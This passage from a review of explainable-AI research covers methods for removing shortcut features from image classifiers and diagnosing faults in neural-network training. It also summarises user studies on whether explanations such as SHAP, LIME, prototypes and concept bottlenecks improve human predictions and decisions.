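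The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD gave the most consistent improvement. SpRAy struggled when the groups were very uneven or the shortcut was complex, as with gender. It was also hard to choose good settings for the methods, because the measured accuracy for a group with two validation pictures can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

These conditions are realistic for rare diseases, but they put DFR at a disadvantage. If the smallest group has eight pictures, a balanced set drawn from the training data has only 32. Earlier successes with DFR and Group DRO relied on hundreds of pictures from the rare groups, so the ranking may not hold for larger datasets. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the test is less independent for that method than for the others.

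### Counterfactuals as training data

CFKD first makes a counterfactual for each training picture, using an image generator to keep the changes realistic and visible. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the altered picture really belongs to the new class.

Suppose the model classifies a face as "not smiling", and the counterfactual changes the class to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder while leaving the mouth alone. The teacher still sees a face that isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. The data now includes an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a case it lacked before. If the counterfactual had turned the mouth into a smile, the model would have used the right feature, and CFKD would have discarded the picture. After retraining, the developer can repeat the process until the teacher agrees with most of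 the class changes.

CFKD creates the missing cases itself, so unlike the other four methods, it can work even if the training data contain none of them. However, the teacher has to judge many pictures, and the work multiplies when there are more than two classes.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reduces the teacher's work to one decision per kind of change. Its method splits the internal representation of a general-purpose image model into thousands of directions and ranks them by how reliably moving along each one changes the classifier's prediction. It then shows the teacher pictures from before and after the move. The method generates counterfactuals up to 2,000 times faster than earlier methods.

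One classifier had to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. A direction automatically named "bin" turned out to change the body of the car, which is valid evidence for the class. Another, named "tracks", represented a central view down a receding railway line, which is a shortcut. One round of CFKD on the "tracks" direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, removing about a fifth of the error.

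### Forbidding a prototype

After a developer deletes a prototype that shows a watermark or a background, the network can relearn the same feature in another prototype. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and co-authors introduced in 2023, therefore keeps a "forget set" of image patches the developer has marked as irrelevant. During retraining, it adds a penalty when the network's prototypes respond to those patches. The penalty is specific to a class, so a developer could penalize the use of water as evidence for "duck" but not for "lake".

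In 2025, Donnelly and co-authors, including Rudin, proposed a way to repair prototype networks without retraining. Their method finds a set of prototype networks with near-optimal performance on the training data. This is called a Rashomon set, a concept Rudin also uses to argue for interpretable models. If a developer rejects a prototype, the software switches to a network in the set that doesn't use it.

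This works only if the set contains such a network. When a watermark is by far the best evidence in the training data, every network that doesn't use it may perform too poorly on those data to be in the set. The developer then needs new prototypes. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out that the method can find them only by picking patches at random.

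### Why deleting a concept can fail

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou's post-hoc concept bottleneck models allow a similar edit, called pruning. The developer sets a concept's weights in the last layer to zero, so the concept no longer affects any prediction.

Suppose a concept model predicts "waterbird" whenever this score is positive:

3 × water + 1 × webbed feet − 2

In this example, all waterbirds have webbed feet and no landbirds do, but the background alone determines how the model classifies a bird. On water, a waterbird scores 2 and a landbird scores 1, so the model classifies both as waterbirds. On land, a waterbird scores −1 and a landbird scores −2, so the model classifies both as landbirds.

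If the developer prunes "water", the highest possible score is −1, and the model classifies every bird as a landbird. The concept "webbed feet" could separate the two kinds perfectly, but the model has to learn a new weight or cut-off to use it.

Retraining can bring the shortcut back. Suppose the model also has a concept "harbour" whose value matches that of "water" in every training picture. Giving "harbour" a weight of 3 restores the old predictions exactly. Even if the developer removes every background concept, a score such as "webbed feet" can still carry information about the background through leakage.

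### Removing concepts and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra designed CBDebug to keep the shortcut from returning. It works on both prototype networks and concept bottlenecks. A person first marks the unwanted prototypes or concepts. CBDebug removes these from the prediction but still uses their scores to estimate which training pictures contain the shortcut. It then weights the pictures so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

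For example, suppose half of the training pictures show waterbirds, half have a water background, and 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water. Waterbirds on water then make up 47.5 percent of the pictures. They would make up 25 percent if class and background were unrelated, so each picture of one gets a weight of 25/47.5, or about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up only 2.5 percent, so each picture of one gets a weight of 25/2.5 = 10.

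Concept scores are graded in practice, so CBDebug trains a small classifier to compute the weights instead of counting groups. The classifier learns to distinguish the real combinations of class and concept scores from combinations with shuffled classes. If p is the estimated probability that a picture's combination is shuffled, the picture's weight is p/(1 − p).

Very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also adds pieces of the unwanted concepts to low-weight pictures, without changing their labels. For example, it might add a patch of bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. It then retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

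Six computer science graduate students marked the shortcuts in two kinds of model, the prototype network PIP-Net and a post-hoc concept bottleneck. One task was to separate waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. The other was to separate cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent for the group on which each model did worst:

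| Repair | PIP-Net: birds | PIP-Net: cats and dogs | Concept model: birds | Concept model: cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deletion helped PIP-Net a little but harmed the concept model. Enouen and Galhotra suspect the number of parts explains the difference. PIP-Net had about 100 to 200 prototypes, while the concept model used only 10 to 30 concepts and may have relied on the background instead of useful concepts.

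The concept model learned new shortcuts when it was retrained in the ordinary way. Before the repair, "forest" and "tree" were among its five strongest concepts for landbirds. After those concepts were deleted and the model was retrained, "bamboo" was in the top five. With CBDebug, all five concepts described the bird.

CBDebug didn't reduce average accuracy in any of these four tests, but its results for the concept model on birds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Weighting alone did slightly better on that test, at 55.6 percent. ProtoPDebug brought no improvement, but the developers of a competing method ran this test, and it covered only one type of prototype network.

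The students agreed on 98 percent of PIP-Net's prototypes for birds and 82 percent for cats and dogs. They agreed only 51 and 45 percent of the time on the concept model's words. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could also do the marking. CBDebug then raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent for a concept model that used gender as a shortcut for recognising blond hair, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent.

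The researchers had put likely shortcuts such as "beach" and "forest" on the students' concept list, but a developer's list may not include the shortcuts a model uses. A developer can't delete a shortcut that no concept or prototype represents, such as the JPEG compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

### SHAP in a tool that diagnoses training faults

An explanation of one model can also help a developer repair another. In *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) built DEFault, a classifier that detects faults in programs that train neural networks. They trained it on 14,652 such programs, about two thirds of which had deliberately inserted faults.

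DEFault first uses measurements from the training run, such as how the error changes over time, to detect a fault and assign it to one of seven categories. If the fault concerns the network's layers, a separate classifier uses structural features of the program, such as the number of neurons. SHAP then ranks these features by how much they contributed to the "layer fault" classification.

One faulty program was meant to classify pictures of car crashes as minor, moderate or severe. The features with the highest SHAP values counted its softmax functions, which convert class scores into probabilities. The program had none, so the developer could see what to add. Across seven real layer faults, SHAP ranked the right feature first in four cases and among the top five in six.

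These SHAP scores explain the classifier that uses structural features, but DEFault detects and categorises faults with other classifiers, which use the training measurements. The scores therefore can't show why DEFault reported a fault. Structural features are also much weaker evidence of a fault. On their own, they distinguished faulty from correct programs with 62.5 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent for the training measurements.

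### From SHAP scores to distances

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents DEFault++, the successor to DEFault, which replaces SHAP with prototypes. DEFault++ diagnoses faults in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It was trained on 5,556 training runs of small language models, half of them with one inserted fault.

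The tool sorts its measurements into 12 or 13 feature groups, such as attention or training dynamics, and a neural network turns each group g into a list of 32 numbers, h_g. Each possible root cause r has a prototype, which is the average of these lists over the training runs with that cause. Unlike a ProtoPNet prototype, it doesn't correspond to any single example. The distance between a new run and a prototype is a sum over the feature groups:

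d(r) = Σ_g ‖h_g − π_{r,g}‖²

Here π_{r,g} is the part of the prototype that belongs to group g. DEFault++ first predicts a fault category, then chooses the nearest root cause within it. To explain the choice, it calculates how much closer each group is to the chosen prototype than to the runner-up. A made-up case with three groups shows the arithmetic:

| Feature group | Distance to chosen cause | Distance to runner-up | Difference | Importance |
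|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection alignment | 1 | 6 | +5 | 62.5% |
| Optimisation | 2 | 5 | +3 | 37.5% |
| Training dynamics | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0% |
| **Total** | **6** | **13** | **+7** | **100%** |

The differences add up exactly to the gap between the two causes. The importance scores leave out negative differences, so a developer who sees only those scores won't learn that training dynamics favoured the runner-up.

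The distances are a built-in explanation because the model uses them to choose the root cause. But they explain only this last step, a choice among two to five causes, and not the choice of fault category, which an ordinary neural network makes. The network also mixes information between related feature groups before it calculates the distances. The importance of "attention" may therefore come partly from measurements in another group, much as a ProtoPNet patch can depend on pixels outside its rectangle.

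To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the two most important feature groups from each diagnosis and recalculated the gap. In every fault category, the gap shrank more than when they removed two random groups. If removing groups means leaving them out of the sum, this result follows from the arithmetic, because the method ranks groups by how much they contribute to the gap. In the made-up case, removing the top two changes the gap from 7 to −1, and no other pair has as large an effect. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that the test concerns the tool's decision and doesn't show that the highlighted groups reveal the true cause of the fault.

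### Eleven real faults

DEFault++ detected transformer faults with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.91 on two types of transformer, compared with 0.57 and 0.70 for DEFault. The improvement doesn't show that prototypes are better than SHAP, because DEFault++ also had measurements from inside the transformer that DEFault lacked.

The researchers then reproduced 11 faults that developers had reported in public software projects. DEFault++ detected eight, categorized all eight correctly and identified the root cause of four. One of the three it missed crashed the program before the tool could take any measurements. Another appeared only when the model generated text, and the third was in the underlying software.

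In one successful case, DEFault++ diagnosed a fault that produced no error message. A program had merged three layers of a model into one to save time, but later training still updated the three old layers, which no longer affected the output. DEFault++ gave 73 percent of the importance to two feature groups, projection alignment and optimisation, which pointed to a mismatch between the layers training updated and the layer the model used. The project's developers fixed the fault by directing the updates to the merged layer.

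### The study with 21 developers

Jahan and colleagues also asked 21 people with transformer experience, many of them graduate students, to choose the right repair in four scenarios based on real faults. Participants had the logs and other evidence in all four scenarios, and a diagnosis from DEFault++ in two. The diagnosis gave the fault category, the root cause and the feature group that supported it. Participants chose the right repair in 35 of 42 cases (83.3 percent) with the diagnosis and in 24 of 42 (57.1 percent) without it.

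| Fault | Root cause shown | Correct repairs without diagnosis | Correct repairs with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | right | 8 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Positional information | wrong | 4 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| Stored attention data | wrong | 7 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Attention variant | wrong | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |

In three of the four scenarios, the diagnosis gave the wrong root cause, yet participants still did better with it. The researchers suggest that the category and the supporting feature group guided participants to the right part of the model. The category was correct in all four scenarios, so the study didn't test what happens when it is wrong. The study also included none of the 3 real faults, out of 11, that DEFault++ had failed to detect.

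The study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the diagnosis, because participants always saw the feature group together with the category and root cause. The category alone might have produced the whole improvement. The study also made no comparison with SHAP. To measure what the prototype explanation adds, researchers would have to give some developers only the diagnosis, others the diagnosis with the feature groups, and others the diagnosis with SHAP scores.

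## How people perform when given each kind of explanation

The developers who used DEFault++ had to choose a repair. People may also want an explanation to help them predict what a model will do, notice when it is wrong, or improve their own decisions. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. A loan officer could know which applicants a model will reject without knowing which of them would have repaid a loan.

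### Predicting what a model will do

In the original Anchors study, participants could skip difficult cases, which favoured narrow rules. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) required participants to answer every case. It tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

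The study compared LIME, Anchors, a decision-boundary method, prototypes and a combination of all four. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends with a different prediction, so it resembles a counterfactual explanation. The prototype model compares a whole input with whole training examples, unlike ProtoPNet, which compares patches.

Students predicted the models' outputs in two kinds of test. In the first, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test. In the second, they saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an altered version, and predicted the output for the altered version, first without explanations and then with them. The models were wrong on half of the original cases, so students couldn't succeed by working out the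 true answer.

The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two columns group the answers by dataset, and the last two group the same answers by kind of test.

| Explanation | Income | Film reviews | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
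| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on the income data and for prototypes on altered cases. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed a real benefit from Anchors or the decision-boundary method. No group repeated the tests without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

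When an anchor doesn't apply to an input, it doesn't help people predict the model's output. In one film review, the model classified "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". Replacing that word with "teary" changed the output to negative, but the rule no longer applied, so it didn't help students predict the change.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they did not reliably improve students' accuracy. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was similar. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness.

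### Different questions and different degrees of faithfulness

A later study, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the best explanation depends on the question. Its two experiments each had 80 online workers, 20 for each type of explanation. In the first, participants had to say whether raising a feature's value would raise the model's output. In the second, they saw plots that summarised 1,000 cases and had to say whether the model's training data contained a fault. The fault replaced the ages of a tenth of the people earning over $50,000 with the average age, 38.

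| Explanation | Effect of raising a feature, correct | Fault in the data, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 40.7% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| LIME | 69.4% | 48.0% |

SHAP was no better than guessing for the first question, as expected from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. But it helped people find the fault in the data, while LIME made no significant difference. A developer who used one method for both tasks would do badly at one of them.

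These studies don't show how much faithfulness itself matters, because the methods also differ in what they measure and how they look. Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied only faithfulness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They simulated a classifier that labelled line graphs using a known part of each one, and highlighted a region that overlapped that part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Each of 200 participants saw one level of overlap. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's output for another 20.

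Participants were less accurate at 70 percent overlap than at 100 percent, but their accuracy did not fall further at 55 percent. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of these still described the wrong rule when asked what the classifier had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so people given a flawed explanation had little sign that it was misleading them.

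### Noticing errors with heat maps and prototypes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell an image classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The bird studies covered two heat map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

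In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked when the model was right | Right species picked when the model was wrong |
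|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet helped them most in the first task, where they accepted right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5 points for Grad-CAM. In the second task, participants using Grad-CAM did well when the model was right but about as well as guessing when it was wrong. The study did not include wrong predictions from either prototype network in the second task.

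Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, even wrong ones. Their studies can't show how much of this trust the explanations caused, because they had no comparison group that judged the predictions without explanations. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had no basis for its judgments.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. The correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree and not significant for ProtoPNet. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch in ProtoPNet.

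The researchers had simplified both prototype explanations after pilot participants found them overwhelming. They left out ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights, and asked people to make only the last two of ProtoTree's decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class departs from how these networks classify an image, and that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. These are fair objections to the comparison, though showing all the scores would have made the explanations even longer.

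Participants valued explanations even though they had difficulty using them. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy were 6.2 percent higher for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 percent higher for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Two trials with fraud analysts

Two trials tested whether explanations improve professional decisions. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three fraud analysts to review an online retailer's transactions. The retailer's model had scored these transactions in the middle range, where a person decides. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial with the same analysts under more realistic conditions.

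In the first trial, half of the transactions were fraudulent. The second used the actual share, 15 percent, and let analysts pass a case to a senior colleague. It also included two sham explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp. The table leaves out a third real method, TreeInterpreter, which performed much like the others.

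| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per case | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and fraud score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
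| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first trial, the fraud score made analysts faster but less accurate, and SHAP appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not significant, even at their lenient 10 percent threshold.

Accuracy is a poor measure of success in the second trial. Because 15 percent of the transactions were fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, despite letting every fraud through. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the transaction. Blocking a legitimate purchase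 cost 0.8 times its value, based on a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing future business worth three times the purchase.

No explanation reduced the loss, and SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision. Analysts reported less confidence with the sham explanations than with the real ones, but they did about as well with them. They were certain of 24 percent of their decisions with the fraud score alone, 27 percent with SHAP and 36 percent with LIME. Only the increase for LIME was significant.

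Both trials had only three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and random features came near the end, so practice may explain why they were faster with random features. In interviews, the analysts said explanations helped them find relevant parts of a transaction. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

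Such trials need a comparison group that sees the model's score but no explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to an earlier study in which five anaesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP than with neither. The improvement could have come entirely from the model's predictions.

### Eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether a different version of SHAP would help more. They compared eight versions, which differed in how they filled in missing features. They collected 3,735 case reviews on five datasets from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Everyone saw the model's score, either alone or with SHAP scores from one of the versions.

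None of the versions significantly improved accuracy, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Three versions raised confidence. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 percent, and the version that filled in features from DiCE's counterfactuals raised them by 55 percent. The interventional version raised them by 11 percent, which could have been chance.

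The researchers used a neural network to estimate the scores quickly. The top-ranked feature matched a slower reference calculation only 53 percent of the time for the DiCE-based version and 63 percent for the conditional version. These two versions raised confidence the most but had the least accurate estimates. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which explanations people would find clear or feel confident about.

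One version used DiCE, but participants saw only feature scores, not the altered cases, so this trial doesn't show whether counterfactuals help analysts. None of the trials above tested whether rejected applicants can use counterfactuals to get a better decision.

### Clinicians and card players with concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues only simulated the corrections people might make to a concept bottleneck model. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such models with people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve dermatology clinicians each classified ten skin photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. They could see and change the model's concept scores, and half also saw heat maps.

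The clinicians were right 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the model on the same images. Those who changed concepts did about as well as those who didn't, with 78.6 and 78.0 percent. Every clinician had both the model and the concepts, so the study can't show whether either helped.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's cards. One version of the model was almost always right, and the other was about 81 percent accurate on test data. The table gives the percentage of participants' moves that matched the best strategy, excluding groups that also saw heat maps.

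| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Correctable concepts, never corrected | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Correctable concepts, corrected at least once | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Showing the concepts improved accuracy, but the evidence is weak, with 13 people per group and a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test. Letting players correct the concept scores brought no significant improvement. Their changes usually made the scores more accurate, but only the less accurate model then made better suggestions. Players with the accurate model could have scored close to 99 percent by always following its suggestions, so they lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

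### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger trial with 705 people, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In it, 363 participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 distinguished two species of sparrow. The researchers chose emails as a familiar task with vague concepts, such as "time pressure", and sparrows as an unfamiliar task with visible concepts, such as "striped chest".

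Each person classified ten items and received one of four levels of support. The models used six concepts, which some participants could switch on or off to see how the prediction changed. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten, and checked the bird photographs by hand to make sure every concept was visible.

| Support | Emails, correct | Birds, correct |
|---|---|---|
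| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and there was no significant difference between the three. For birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label.

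Participants were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. In the bird task, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. In the email task, they changed 22 percent and 9 percent. However, 30 of the 86 people who could correct concepts in the bird task never did so, nor did 31 of the 87 in the email task.

When the researchers excluded these people, accuracy in the bird task rose from 83 to 86 percent, significantly higher than the 79 percent for the label alone (p = 0.049). Excluding them made no difference in the email task.

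### Self-selection

The advantage in the bird task may come from self-selection. The researchers assigned people to the four kinds of support, but people chose whether to correct a concept. Those who did may have been more careful and might have scored well with any support. The published averages imply that people who never made a correction were right about 77 percent of the time. The label-only group presumably also included less careful people, but nobody could identify and exclude them.

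Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion should then have raised accuracy for emails too. This is reasonable, but care may matter more for comparing unfamiliar birds than for reading emails. A fairer test would require everyone in one group to review the concepts before answering. Until then, the more reliable comparison is between everyone who could correct concepts and everyone who saw only the label, which showed no significant difference.

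In the bird task, the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group without support and 9 were in the group with correctable concepts. The researchers suggest that people without support weren't used to reading text on the screen and overlooked the instructions. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than the support they received.

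### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong. In Bogani and colleagues' trial, someone who always followed the model would have been right 80 percent of the time. To do better, people had to reject some of its errors without rejecting too many of its correct predictions.

In the email task, concepts reduced overreliance on the model. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its label were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who also saw concepts they couldn't change. On the other emails, the overall averages imply that both groups were right about 87 percent of the time. Because the model was wrong on only one email in five, people's overall accuracy rose by just two percentage points.

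Other explanations may increase overreliance. Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations made people follow a model more often, whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat higher confidence without higher accuracy as a warning sign of overreliance. To measure it directly, they would have to count how often analysts followed wrong predictions.

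### Why a faithful explanation may not improve decisions

A faithful explanation describes how the model works, but people also need facts about the world to make a good decision. Knowing why a model rejected a loan applicant helps a loan officer correct the decision only if the officer has relevant information that the model lacks. Users can easily check a concept such as "striped chest" by looking at the photograph. A fraud analyst who sees a SHAP score for a billing address has no similar way to tell whether the model should have used the address.

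People may also be unable to interpret a faithful explanation. BagNet predicts the species whose heat map contains the most evidence, so in principle people can find its prediction by comparing the maps. Kim and colleagues' participants identified the prediction only 50 percent of the time when it was right and 30 percent when it was wrong. BagNet's explanations were more faithful than Grad-CAM's in the FunnyBirds tests, yet people picked the right bird more often with Grad-CAM when the model was right.

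Finally, an explanation may repeat what people already know. The fraud analysts could see the whole transaction, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts. An explanation can still help if it draws attention to evidence people would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much better people could do if they made full use of the information in front of them. In two earlier studies, the potential gain over the AI's prediction alone was roughly 10 percent for detecting deceptive text and 15 percent for judging sentiment. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out which information they fail to use, then choosing explanations that supply it.
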